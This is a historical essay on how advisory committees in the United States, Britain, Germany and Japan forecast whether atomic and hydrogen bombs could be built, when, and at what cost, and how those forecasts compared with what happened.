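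The committee did not meet again until 28 April 1940. By then physicists had shown that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, a rare form that makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. There were also reports that a large part of a research institute in Berlin was now working on uranium. Those at the meeting generally felt that the work should go faster, but the committee made no recommendation because the carbon measurement at Columbia would soon be ready.

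The measurement was ready within three weeks and was favourable, showing that carbon absorbed appreciably fewer neutrons than physicists had thought. On 15 June a group that Briggs had called together recommended $40,000 for further measurements and about $100,000 for materials for an "intermediate experiment", a test structure of uranium and graphite about a fifth to a quarter of the size thought necessary for a chain reaction. Columbia's contract for the $40,000 was signed on 8 November. Until then its researchers had spent about $3,200 of the original $6,000 on materials. The committee had waited a few weeks that spring for the measurement, and the contract followed almost six months after the result.

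### What the spending shows

Part of that delay came from a reorganisation. In June 1940 Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee to pay for military research, with Bush in charge, and put the uranium committee under it. Bush removed the uranium committee's military members and added physicists. For security he also barred foreign-born scientists from membership. This excluded the idea's best-informed supporters, Fermi, Szilard, Wigner and Edward Teller, who had first brought the subject to the government, although Briggs let one of his members consult Wigner and Teller often. On jets, by contrast, Bush excluded the engine makers because they might be biased against the idea.

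Spending roughly indicates how strongly officials believed in the project. By November 1941 they had approved sixteen uranium projects totalling about $300,000. By then Bush's organisation had approved several million dollars for the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), at least ten times as much. Smyth adds that even one fairly minor section of the organisation had $136,000 for work that proved valuable but could never have mattered as much as uranium.

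The comparison with radar needs care because radar had much better evidence behind it. British scientists had brought the essential new component to Washington in the autumn of 1940, and MIT began work in November and had a crude set running by January. Radar was plainly going to be useful in the current war. The uranium researchers had nothing comparable to show. Pegram wrote in August 1940 that the spring's experiments had not proved that a chain reaction was possible, but had come even less close to ruling it out. Someone could therefore think a bomb was possible and still favor a small budget, if they also thought that it was unlikely or would come too late.

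*The Academy in World War II*, the National Academies' own history, records that most members of the enlarged committee saw fission as a future source of power and did not expect it to produce a weapon in the coming war. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's closest colleagues, objected to including uranium work in the defence programme at all, because he thought it was pure research that would tie up leading physicists needed for more urgent work.

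### The review of May 1941

In the spring of 1941 Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, began pressing for faster progress. Karl Compton, the president of MIT, passed Lawrence's views to Bush and warned that Briggs was moving too slowly and that the British were ahead. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. Smyth credits Briggs with the idea, saying that Briggs wanted an impartial opinion and asked Bush to obtain one. Bush may have been responding to both Compton and Briggs.

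The reviewers were not entirely impartial. Their chairman was Karl's brother Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, and Lawrence was a member. The other active members were two academic physicists and a retired research director of General Electric. They met Briggs's committee on 30 April, met again on 5 May, and reported on 17 May.

The National Academy of Sciences committee recommended an intensified effort for six months. It thought that the results would probably show the need for a large programme, but said they might instead show that vigorous work was no longer justified. It put the odds of a chain reaction at "better than even" and thought that it might come within 18 months. Then it gave a separate forecast for each of three military uses:

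- Radioactive material to scatter over enemy territory could not be ready less than a year after the first chain reaction, and so not before 1943.
- Power for submarines and other ships would take at least three years from the first chain reaction.
- Atomic bombs "can hardly be anticipated before 1945".

The committee explained that these dates assumed normal development under high pressure. Luck might shorten some of them, but it thought delays more likely.

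This was good advisory work because an official could see which result each date depended on and revise the dates when that result came in. The committee also divided the spending into stages. The intermediate experiment at Columbia would cost $174,000 and finish in about July 1942. Planning for the full chain reaction in graphite, which would cost between $500,000 and $1 million, could begin only after that experiment. The committee asked for a similar group to review the evidence again in about November 1941, before the government began the next stage.

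The report is weaker on the choice between methods. Fermi gave graphite an even chance, and the committee considered it less promising for slowing neutrons than beryllium or heavy water. It supported graphite, which eventually worked, mainly because it was available. For the next six months the committee wanted to emphasise beryllium, which a group at Compton's own university was studying at his suggestion. Beryllium turned out to be too hard to produce in quantity, and the programme made little use of it. Compton may simply have believed in the material he knew best, but a reader in Washington would have needed to know of his connection to the work.

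The committee also wrote that everyone in America and Britain who had studied the subject closely seemed to agree that it was important. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who thought the subject unimportant had little reason to study it closely.

Bush was disappointed because he wanted to know whether uranium could affect the war, and most of the report was about research and power. Some of his staff balked at spending $350,000 on anything so uncertain. The Academy's historians say he realised that he had asked the wrong question. Frank Jewett, the Academy's president, had asked the committee in its appointment letter whether the state of knowledge and the likelihood of useful applications justified more money and more pressure. The committee answered yes, which gave Bush little idea of whether anyone could build a bomb.

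### July and November

In June Bush asked the Academy how far and how quickly the results could be put to practical use if the research succeeded. Two industrial engineers joined the committee. Compton was in South America, so William Coolidge, the former General Electric research director, submitted the report on 11 July. The committee supported the May proposals but declined to give a real engineering appraisal, because nobody had yet produced a controlled chain reaction. It could offer only "reasonable hopes" for what it called a "radically new thing".

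This disappointed Bush again, but it was an honest answer, because no panel could estimate the cost of a factory for a process that nobody had shown to work. The report also contained the year's most important new evidence, which came from Lawrence's laboratory. A chain reaction in ordinary uranium would produce a new element, later named plutonium, which appeared to split as readily as uranium-235 and which chemists could separate far more easily. The May report had mentioned this possibility, and by July experiments supported it. A chain reaction now looked like a route to a bomb as well as a source of power. A week later, Bush's organisation approved $267,000.

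Bush changed his mind because of a British report, which reached him in draft that same month and concluded that a bomb was practicable. Conant changed his mind too. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him telling Lawrence and Arthur Compton in September that they had now given him plans for "a definite, highly effective weapon", and that the country must build it first. On 9 October Bush saw Roosevelt, who agreed to expand the research but reserved the decision to build production plants. Bush asked the Academy for its third report that same day, so the report could support the decision to expand but could not have caused it.

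Three more members joined the committee, among them an explosives expert and an authority on separating isotopes, the different forms of an element. This time the committee had to answer a specific question, whether uranium-235 could be made to explode and with what effect. It reported on 6 November that a sufficient mass of uranium-235, brought together quickly, would make an immensely destructive bomb, and that this was "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". It thought bombs might be available in significant quantity in three or four years if the country made every possible effort.

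Compton's draft of 16 October had been much less confident, putting the chances of building successful bombs at "only about even". The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the November sentence describes what will happen if somebody has enough uranium-235, while the October odds were about practical feasibility, including whether anybody could obtain that much. But the committee was also more confident in November that industry could separate the uranium, and the passages that Smyth reprints contain no odds for the project as a whole. An official who read only the final version could easily have thought the committee was nearly certain that the factories would work, when it was nearly certain only about the physics.

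Little new evidence appeared in those three weeks to explain the change of tone. The National Academies history points to Lawrence's urging and the approach of war, and notes that the committee heard on 21 October from Marcus Oliphant, a physicist on the British committee. The second draft, five days later, was far more positive. Smyth wrote that the British and American reports were independent evaluations, since Bush had not shown the Academy the British document. The minutes make that hard to accept. The Americans had done their own calculations, but Oliphant had also told them what the British believed, so the agreement between the two reports counts for somewhat less than Smyth suggested.

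In its November report, the committee could estimate how much uranium-235 a bomb would need only to within a factor of fifty, because physicists had not measured a key property of the material precisely. This was precise enough for deciding whether to go ahead. If a bomb was practical at both ends of the range, officials did not need to know where in the range the answer lay. In Smyth's summary of the position at the end of 1941, the size of a bomb was almost certainly within practical limits. Officials would need a better figure before they could settle how much uranium-235 the factories had to produce, but the experiments to obtain one could continue in the meantime.

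Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. On 6 December, the day before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Conant told the uranium committee that there would be an "all out" effort. The Smyth Report says that nobody had formally consulted the committee about its reorganisation, though most of its members strongly supported the plan. On 18 December Lawrence received $400,000 for one method of separating isotopes, more than the government had approved for all sixteen projects up to November.

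Laboratory work explained little of this jump, since Smyth wrote that the tangible progress since the summer of 1940 "was not great". No one had produced a chain reaction or separated an appreciable amount of uranium-235. Fermi's second test structure, in the autumn of 1941, gave about 87 new neutrons for every 100 it started with, and a chain reaction needs more than 100. Purer materials and a better arrangement would raise the figure, but nobody could be certain they would raise it enough. Smyth thought the psychological change might have mattered more than the technical one. More people had become used to the idea, and war was close. The odds of success had improved somewhat, and the consequences of being wrong if Germany succeeded first had come to seem enormous, so a rational official would have taken the project more seriously for both reasons.

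### The forecasts against the outcome

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chain reaction: better than even odds, perhaps within 18 months (May 1941) | 2 December 1942, about two weeks later than that |
| Radioactive material as a weapon: not before 1943 (May 1941) | The United States never adopted it |
| Power for ships: at least three years after the first chain reaction (May 1941) | The first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955, twelve years after |
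| Bombs: hardly before 1945 (May 1941) | First test in July 1945 |
| Bombs in quantity: three or four years with every effort (November 1941) | First test after three years and eight months, two bombs used the next month |
| Separating enough uranium-235: $50 million to $100 million (November 1941) | About $1 billion, out of roughly $2 billion for the whole project |

The dates for the chain reaction and the bomb were remarkably accurate, but three of the May forecasts gave only an earliest date. "Hardly before 1945" would have been just as correct if the first bomb had appeared in 1950, and the forecast for ships, also correct, was similarly easy to meet. The November forecast deserves more credit because it could have proved either too early or too late.

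The cost estimate was too low by a factor of ten or more, and the extra spending helped the project meet the predicted dates. In May 1942 the leaders of the programme still could not tell which way of producing bomb material would work best. According to Gosling, they recommended pushing ahead with all four methods under consideration, regardless of cost. They asked for $85 million in contracts over the following year or so, for pilot plants and the first full-scale plants. Had the government held the project to the Academy's budget, it would have had to choose one method and wait to see whether the choice was right. The project kept to the schedule because the government paid for several methods at once. The committee had said that its date depended on "all possible effort", but its cost estimate did not allow for how much that effort would cost.

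The forecast about radioactive weapons was a mild false alarm. Smyth and Wigner studied the idea in December 1941 and did not recommend it, but the government took the reasonable precaution of planning defences in case Germany tried it.

### Was Briggs too slow?

Lawrence and Karl Compton complained that the uranium committee moved too slowly and neglected promising alternatives. The dates support the first complaint. Briggs's own advisers recommended the intermediate experiment in June 1940, but Fermi's group did not set up its first structure until about July 1941. Pegram reported in February 1941 that a lack of materials was delaying the experiment. The structure contained about a seventh of the uranium oxide that the committee had recommended buying in November 1939.

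Briggs's defenders can say that he had little evidence to act on. Fermi had called the bomb a possible chimera, and as late as May 1941 Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who was working on the problem at Columbia, thought every method then under study might fail. Briggs also had a large laboratory to run. NIST's *World War II Research (1941-45)*, a history of the Bureau of Standards, reports that on the day Germany invaded Poland he offered to test strategic materials for the government and to raise the Bureau's output of optical glass from 9,000 pounds a year to 75,000. The Academy's reviewers, including Lawrence, congratulated his committee in May 1941 on its "excellent progress", although they were unlikely to offend the committee in a report that also asked for its cooperation.

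This defence justifies not building factories in 1940, but it is much less convincing about the experiments. The evidence was thin largely because nobody had bought enough graphite and uranium to improve it, and $140,000 was very little to pay for a better idea of whether an atomic bomb was possible. Conant's worry about physicists doesn't excuse the delay either, because buying graphite would have taken hardly anyone away from radar. Arthur Compton's committee found that most of the cost was for materials, and that most of the scientists working on uranium at Columbia and Chicago were not suited to important posts in other defence projects.

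Briggs was not the only one responsible for the delay. The Army and Navy supplied the first $6,000, and Bush, who had approved the $140,000 in July 1940, controlled the contracts from then on. Briggs could have pressed them harder, and Lawrence showed in 1941 how much one insistent scientist could achieve. The effect of the lost months is less clear. An earlier test structure might have brought forward both the chain reaction and plutonium. But a uranium bomb needed enormous separation plants, which nobody knew how to design in 1940.

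## The MAUD Committee, and how Britain, Germany and Japan answered the same question

The British report that changed Bush's mind in the summer of 1941 came from an inquiry that hardly anyone expected to succeed. In 1939 Henry Tizard, a chemist who chaired the British government's scientific committee on air defence, reportedly put the odds against an atomic bomb at 100,000 to 1. Two years later the MAUD Committee concluded that a bomb was practicable and might be ready by the end of 1943. German and Japanese physicists also thought a bomb was possible, but they expected it to come too late for the war.

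Nobody could have calculated odds of 100,000 to 1 in 1939, and Tizard probably meant only that the idea was very unlikely to work. Even taken literally, his figure didn't rule out an inquiry. At those odds, a £1,000 experiment is worth running if missing the bomb would cost more than £100 million, provided the experiment gives the right answer in time to be useful. Losing a war to a Germany armed with atomic bombs would have cost Britain far more than that.

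British universities began some research on explosive chain reactions. *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983), which draws on the official history, describes slow progress and discouraging first results. When war broke out, the government moved resources to defence projects that looked more urgent and promising.

### The memorandum of March 1940

Physicists who imagined an atomic bomb in 1939 generally assumed that it would need a large amount of ordinary uranium. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*, Einstein's letter to Roosevelt described a bomb that would have to travel by ship. A bomb too heavy for any aircraft would have had little military use, even if it worked.

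Marcus Oliphant had recruited Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazi rule, to the University of Birmingham. Roff (2019), in *Making the Jitterbug Work*, notes that they had no clearance for Oliphant's secret radar research. They worked instead on uranium, which the government considered less important. In March 1940 they asked what would happen if somebody could separate pure uranium-235, and concluded that a fairly small mass would explode. They compared the energy released to that of 1,000 tons of dynamite, and thought the blast would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city (Frisch and Peierls, 1940, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*).

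Tizard's odds applied to a huge device made of ordinary uranium, whereas the memorandum was about a bomb made of uranium-235. If Frisch and Peierls were right, an aircraft could carry the bomb, and the main obstacle was industrial, because somebody would have to separate uranium-235 on a scale nobody had attempted.

The memorandum was only a calculation. It depended on a property of uranium-235 that nobody had measured, because nobody had a large enough pure sample, so Frisch and Peierls assumed a plausible value. They considerably underestimated how much material a bomb would need, although the true amount was still small enough for an aircraft to carry. Their argument was strong enough to justify experiments but not to justify building a factory.

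Oliphant sent the memorandum to Tizard with a covering letter. He thought the government should take the idea seriously, "if only to make sure that the other side are not occupied" in making such a bomb. This reason held even if the bomb would probably not work, because wrongly dismissing it would be too dangerous for Britain.

### A committee that did its own research

Tizard set up a committee, which first met on 10 April 1940. Ptak (2008) lists the members as George Thomson (chairman), Oliphant, Patrick Blackett, James Chadwick, Philip Moon and John Cockcroft. All six were physicists, and several had worked under Rutherford, who had dismissed atomic energy as moonshine. Frisch and Peierls were not members at first because of their Austrian and German origins.

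The name MAUD came from a mistake. After Germany occupied Denmark, Niels Bohr sent Frisch a telegram that ended with a message for "Cockcroft and Maud Ray Kent". The physicists suspected a coded reference to radium or uranium, but Maud Ray had been governess to Bohr's children and lived in Kent.

The committee directed the research it was judging, dividing the work among four universities and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), Britain's largest chemical company. Liverpool measured the nuclear properties, Birmingham worked on the theory, Oxford studied how to separate uranium-235, and Cambridge studied the slower reaction that might produce power. ICI contributed chemistry and engineering. When members had a doubt, one of their laboratories could often investigate it, whereas Briggs's committee in Washington spent much of 1940 waiting for one measurement and one contract. But the British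 arrangement also meant people who had spent a year on the bomb would decide whether to recommend it.

By the end of 1940, according to Fakley, no experiment had upset the prediction of Frisch and Peierls, and the researchers had shown that industry could separate uranium-235. But in March 1941 Peierls wrote to Frisch that Oliphant thought it almost hopeless to persuade the authorities. Oliphant expected nobody to pay for a large scheme until somebody had seen the heat from a chain reaction. He was wrong, as the British and American governments both committed themselves before anyone had produced a chain reaction.

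In the report it finished that July, the MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had "entered the project with more skepticism than belief" and had become increasingly convinced as they went on. Writers often say this to win over a sceptical reader, and it was hardly true of Oliphant, but it was probably true of most of the others, given the poor results of 1939. An official learns more from a panel that changes its mind because of new results than from one that keeps its original view.

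### The report and its reviewers

The MAUD Committee considered the bomb practicable and "likely to lead to decisive results in the war". It expected an explosion equivalent to 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant that could supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million (roughly $20 million at the time). After consulting an engineer at Metropolitan-Vickers, ICI expected to have enough uranium-235 for one bomb by the end of 1943. The committee wanted the work to have the highest priority and said the money would not be wasted even if the war ended before a bomb was ready, since no nation would want to be without such a weapon.

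The members admitted that the largest gap in their evidence was that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. Even the smallest possible bomb would take a great deal of time and money. This made the bomb harder to investigate in stages than the jet engine, for which a convincing test had cost $20,000 or $30,000. The committee still found a way to divide the spending. Britain could start planning a factory at once, but would not need to spend really large sums until engineers had tested a small version of the separation plant. That test would reduce the industrial doubts, but the physics would have to rest on calculation and laboratory measurements.

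The committee's date was much less reliable than its verdict. It assumed that no major difficulty "of an entirely unforeseen character" would arise, a large assumption about an industrial process that nobody had carried out. The American separation plants cost about $1 billion, fifty times the British estimate, and by August 1945 they had supplied material for one bomb. That bomb was about eight times as powerful as the committee had expected.

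The committee also assumed a particular way of obtaining the material. Gosling explains that it recommended one method of separating uranium-235 and dismissed three others, along with plutonium. Smyth attributes the neglect of plutonium to a shortage of people. Fakley adds that the British doubted whether plutonium would work and did not know what Lawrence's laboratory had already found. The Americans went on to use plutonium and two of the three rejected methods. The mistake did little damage because the committee needed only one workable design to conclude that a bomb was possible. Buckingham's assumptions about the jet mattered much more, since a panel that rejects a technology has to be right about every possible design.

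The report then went to the Defence Services Panel, part of the government's Scientific Advisory Committee. The panel supported the project but reportedly thought the timetable too short. According to the encyclopedia article *Tube Alloys*, the panel reported on 24 September and favoured a pilot plant in Britain and a production plant in Canada. The National Archives dates the panel's file on the MAUD report to 22–24 September.

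By then Winston Churchill had already decided. In late August his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had told him that the people working on the bomb put the odds at ten to one on success within two years. Cherwell himself put them no higher than even, and perhaps at two to one against, but he was clear that Britain had to go ahead. On 30 August Churchill passed the matter to the Chiefs of Staff, remarking that he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but did not want to stand in the way of improvement.

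Cherwell's advice came close to what Jeffrey wanted from scientists. He gave Churchill two estimates, said whose they were, and kept his recommendation separate from both. Churchill could see that the enthusiasts were more confident than their reviewer, and that going ahead made sense even at the reviewer's odds.

The panel's doubts about the timetable were justified. Brown points out in *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years* that a year after the report, Britain lacked the steel and the skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Officials later studied a purely British programme and concluded that it could not influence the war in Europe. In 1943 Britain spent about half a million pounds on the work, while the Americans expected their project to cost more than a billion dollars. But the MAUD Committee had left open where the plant should go, and its members had been discussing a move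 to America for months.

### Why Washington listened

American officials could have learned most of this earlier. The National Academies history records that Cockcroft disclosed some British findings in Washington in autumn 1940, as part of Tizard's scientific mission. The Frisch and Peierls memorandum also reached Washington, but Roff says that nobody circulated it among American physicists. According to Ptak, Oliphant later recalled that Briggs had put the British reports in his safe.

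In July 1941 Bush and Conant received a draft of the MAUD report through their liaison office in London. The draft described a plant and gave a cost estimate and a timetable. A few days earlier, the National Academy of Sciences had sent them its second report, in which the engineers declined to estimate the cost of a plant for a process that nobody had shown to work.

The British figures turned out to be badly wrong, but the report was still much more useful to Bush than a refusal. He could ask other scientists to check each step of its argument, and he could compare the date it predicted with the likely length of the war. He had wanted to know whether uranium could affect the war, and the Academy's reviewers had twice failed to tell him.

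Gosling also stresses the MAUD scientists' reputation with Bush, Conant and Roosevelt. The Tizard mission had brought the Americans the new radar component that made MIT's work possible, so they had recently seen a British scientific claim hold up. Success with radar was weak evidence about uranium, but it was a sensible reason to read the report carefully. The report was also an uncomfortable reminder that German scientists had discovered fission almost three years before.

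Oliphant visited the United States in August, partly to learn why the Uranium Committee had stalled. The Nuclear Museum records that he met Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Fermi. His instructions allowed him to share information freely with people who already knew about the project, but he discussed the MAUD report with Lawrence in front of Robert Oppenheimer, a Berkeley physicist, without realising that Oppenheimer knew nothing about it. Conant complained to Bush that "Oliphant's behaviour does not help the cause of secrecy!"

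Roff probably gives Oliphant too much credit in saying he jump-started the American commitment, because Bush and Conant had seen the draft before he arrived. He mattered more to the scientists, who had not seen it. Lawrence and Compton, who both sat on the Academy's reviewing committee, suggested to Conant in September that the committee write a third report.

### How independent were the two reviews?

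The Academy's third report reached Roosevelt in November 1941 as an endorsement of the British conclusion. It would have been strong confirmation if the Americans had reached their answer independently, but accounts differ on whether they did. Smyth called the two reports independent, but Fakley writes that the Academy's committee received copies of the British reports. *British Mission*, a short Los Alamos history, describes the American review as a study of the British findings.

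The American report contains better evidence than any of these later accounts. In it, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) committee disagreed with a conclusion about blast damage that it attributed to the British physicist G. I. Taylor, and added: "Not having seen his calculation, we are unable to judge its reliability." Taylor's study was an appendix to the MAUD report, so the committee can't have been working from a complete copy. It also seems to have heard a garbled version of his findings. It believed he had equated the bomb's destructiveness with that of TNT releasing the same energy, but according to the Churchill Archives Centre, he had calculated that the blast would be only 30 to 50 per cent as strong.

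But the Americans had seen some British work. An appendix to their report cites a secret British manuscript by the physicist Maurice Pryce and compares its results with American calculations. Oliphant had put the British case to two of the committee's members during his visit. Bush had also told Compton which technical questions to answer, and Gosling says this was partly to verify the MAUD results. Fakley is probably wrong that the committee had the full reports, but Smyth was wrong to call the evaluations independent, because the British had supplied the idea of the bomb, the question about it and some of the answers.

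The American estimates of cost and time are more likely to have been independent, because they differ from the British ones. The Academy's committee expected the separation plant to cost at least two and a half times the British figure, and the bombs to take longer. Both American estimates were closer to the truth. Bush told Roosevelt that the Academy's report was more conservative than the British one.

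Suppose an official thinks a proposed bomb is as likely to work as not, and believes that a panel would approve 80 per cent of the bombs that would work and 20 per cent of those that would not. One favourable report raises the probability that the bomb will work to 80 per cent. A second raises it to 94 per cent if it is fully independent, but leaves it at 80 if its writers copied the first. The Academy's verdict on the physics falls between these two cases, because its members did their own calculations but knew what answer the British had reached. Scientists tend to look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with the one they expect.

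The overstatement did little harm in 1941, because 80 per cent was already more than enough to justify the next stage. If Roosevelt had needed near-certainty before spending anything, the difference between 80 and 94 per cent could have changed his decision.

### Germany: possible, but not for this war

The MAUD Committee worried that Germany was working along the same lines. It knew that the Germans had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, and it wrote in its report that its own methods were "likely to suggest themselves to any capable physicist".

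Germany organised its research before Britain did. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of the wartime programmes, describes how the Army Ordnance Department took over uranium research within days of the outbreak of war. The department ordered a civilian group to stop work, seized the group's uranium oxide and summoned physicists to Berlin. The comparison attributes much of the later difference between the German and American programmes to organisation and management.

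The German advisers thought a bomb was possible. By 1941 Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the programme, had concluded that one could in principle be made with either uranium-235 or plutonium. But according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), he expected both routes to take many years. In 1942 the authorities gave up the military project because they judged it too expensive, too slow and useless for winning the war. Heisenberg moved to Berlin and continued working on an experimental reactor.

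Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled after the war that the physicists had told him in 1942 to expect nothing for three or four years. If he remembered correctly, Germany received the same forecast that the Academy's committee had given Washington a few months earlier. The Americans took it as a reason to start immediately, since they could expect to still be fighting in 1945 and could afford several methods at once. Germany had planned for a short war, and while it seemed to be winning it had little use for a weapon that would arrive years later, so the Germans saw the forecast as a reason to stop.

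Historians still argue about whether the German physicists wanted to succeed. According to the 2016 account, which is sympathetic to him, Heisenberg was very happy with the decision because it spared him a moral choice about working on a bomb. An adviser who doesn't want a project has a reason to dwell on its difficulties. But whatever his motives, his forecast was reasonable for Germany. The American project took three years and eight months from the Academy's report to the first test, even with far more money and no enemy bombers over its factories.

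The Germans also appear to have made at least one mistake about the physics. An early measurement suggested that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a chain reaction, although Fermi's group had found the opposite. This left the German reactor dependent on heavy water, which was scarce. Whether the mistake was really about physics is disputed, because some army scientists may have realised that purer graphite would work and judged it too expensive.

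The more serious misjudgement was about other countries. Heisenberg had been roughly right about what Germany could do, and seems to have assumed that nobody else could do much better. When he heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, as a prisoner in England, he at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic.

### Japan: beyond anyone's reach

A Japanese navy committee made that assumption explicit. It met several times between July 1942 and March 1943 to consider whether Japan could develop a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016). That account says Captain Yoji Ito headed the committee, while others name Yoshio Nishina, the country's leading nuclear physicist, as chairman. The committee thought that the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither the Americans nor the Germans could finish one during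 the war. It expected Japan to need ten years, and then disbanded.

Fermi's group in Chicago produced the first chain reaction in December 1942, while the committee was still meeting. The war ended less than two and a half years after the committee's last session.

Only fragments of the Japanese committee's reasoning survive in the accounts available in English. Guinnessy's *Atomic plans return to Japan* quotes Herbert York, an American nuclear weapons expert, as believing that Nishina had said not even the United States could develop a bomb during the war. York's recollection is second-hand but agrees with the committee's verdict.

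The army's own project, under Nishina, continued. An army report of October 1940 had already judged a bomb possible and identified the supply of uranium as a crucial problem. Nishina's team concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but not technically feasible. Some historians suspect that he kept the project going largely to pay for his cyclotrons, the machines he used for nuclear research. His military liaison knew too little about the subject to have noticed, and once asked why the army should not simply use the same weight of ordinary explosive.

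The Japan Times (2003) reports scholars' estimates that Japan's army spent the equivalent of $500,000 and its navy $150,000, compared with about $2 billion in the United States. Steel was so scarce that military leaders once considered scrapping a battleship to supply the army's team. *Wartime Nuclear Weapons Research in Germany and Japan* (Grunden, Walker and Yamazaki, 2005) compares the institutional support for the two countries' projects as well as the scientists' performance and motives.

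### Mistakes about nature and mistakes about rivals

Even with a perfect theory of an atomic explosion, Japan would not have had a bomb in 1945, because Nishina would still have had almost no uranium, a few small machines and half a million dollars. The Japan Times nevertheless traces Japan's failure to flaws in his theory.

Tizard made a different mistake, a scientific one about which material to consider. He was judging a device made of ordinary uranium. The physicists Frisch and Peierls corrected that assumption without any laboratory results, and the British government changed its policy within weeks.

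The Japanese navy committee agreed with the MAUD Committee that a bomb was possible, but it misjudged how much steel, electricity and skilled labour the United States could divert to one uncertain project while fighting two wars. The Manhattan Project cost less than 1 per cent of what the Americans spent on the Second World War. Physics could not have corrected the committee's mistake. An economist or an engineer who knew American industry could have said more about its capacity than a nuclear physicist in Tokyo, who knew mainly how hard it was to get supplies from his own navy.

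The British made a similar but milder error in the other direction, thinking the bomb so cheap that a country under siege might build it in two and a half years. When their scientists saw the American programme in 1943, its scale astonished them, and Chadwick abandoned the idea of a wartime project in England. The MAUD Committee's low estimate may have helped the project begin, because Churchill would have found it harder to approve a plant in August 1941 if anyone had told him that the true cost was closer to £250 million.

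The mistake about America made little difference to the Japanese navy's decision. Captain Ito turned to radar, which Japan needed and could build, and he would still have lacked uranium if the forecast had been better. The mistake might have mattered more to the government in Tokyo, which had to judge how long it could go on fighting the United States. But the navy had asked its physicists what Japan should build, and they treated America's prospects as a side question.

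## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

In October 1949 a committee of American scientists told the government that a hydrogen bomb could probably be made to work, but advised against an all-out effort to build one. A hydrogen bomb adds the fusion of light nuclei to the fission used in the bombs of 1945, and physicists expected it to be a hundred to a thousand times as powerful as those bombs. President Truman overruled the committee. The first test succeeded three years later, using an idea that nobody had thought of when the committee met.

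Physicists had been making forecasts about the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, since the war. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces these forecasts through the archives. In May 1945 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, thought the weapon would take at least three years. Edward Teller, its most persistent advocate, wrote that October that the country could have one in five years. A conference at Los Alamos in April 1946, whose report Teller helped write, judged the detailed design workable on the whole and expected simple changes to fix any faults. A year later Oppenheimer thought nobody could settle within five years whether the weapon was feasible. Hardly anyone was working on the question. By Teller's count, three senior physicists spent about eleven months in total on it from 1947 to 1949.

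Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, complained in 1945 that "feasible" was "a weasel word", because it covered everything from a laboratory experiment to a finished bomb. He thought the only way to settle whether something was feasible was to build it.

### The committee and its questions

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons. On 5 October he proposed an effort on the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, as large as the Manhattan Project if necessary. The Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a nine-member panel that Congress had created to advise the Commission on scientific and technical matters.

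Oppenheimer was chairman. The other members at the meeting were James Conant, the president of Harvard; the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi; Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech; the metallurgist Cyril Smith; Hartley Rowe, an engineer; and Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories. The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should refuse to make it.

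Most of the Commission's questions were about strategy and resources, not physics. It asked whether to concentrate on atomic bombs or pursue the Super, which would compete with them for reactor capacity, and how many scientists, what facilities and how much money the Super would require. It also asked whether the United States would use such a weapon, and whether one would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs. The Commission had therefore invited the scientists to address military and foreign policy, though critics later complained that they had strayed into both.

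The committee heard from diplomats, generals and physicists. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the weapon's main value would be psychological. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, described serious technical problems. But the committee missed some of the strongest technical opinions on both sides. Robert Serber, a Berkeley theorist, already believed that the Super as then conceived would never work, but was pleased that he did not have to discuss it. Luis Alvarez, who was campaigning for the weapon, was not invited and stood at the entrance watching people come and go.

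### Better than even

In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) said that no experiment short of a full test would do much to show whether a particular model worked. Theory could not settle the question either, because the conditions inside the weapon were so unfamiliar. It might take many tests to find a workable model, or to establish that there was none. The committee declined to give odds for any particular model, but it believed that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years".

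A panel can judge, without contradicting itself, that a technology will probably work and that each approach to it will probably fail. If five independent approaches each have a 15 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 56 per cent. Real approaches share assumptions and often fail together, so the true figure would be lower. The committee did not explain how it had reached its own estimate.

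The committee largely separated its estimate of whether the hydrogen bomb, or Super, could be built from its advice on whether to build it. One part of the report covers atomic bombs, which the committee wanted in greater numbers and variety. The next describes the Super and gives the odds of success, and a third lists what all eight members agreed on. The members' separate recommendations are in two statements that Oppenheimer, in his covering letter, described as attached to the report "but not a part of it". An official could accept the odds and reject the recommendations, as Truman eventually did.

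The separation was not complete. Before giving any odds, the committee said that none of its members would endorse a high-priority programme, largely because of the technical nature of the weapon. The majority's statement instead gives the danger to mankind as the main reason, and adds that it is "by no means certain that the weapon can be developed at all". That wording is consistent with odds slightly better than even, but it sounds much more pessimistic.

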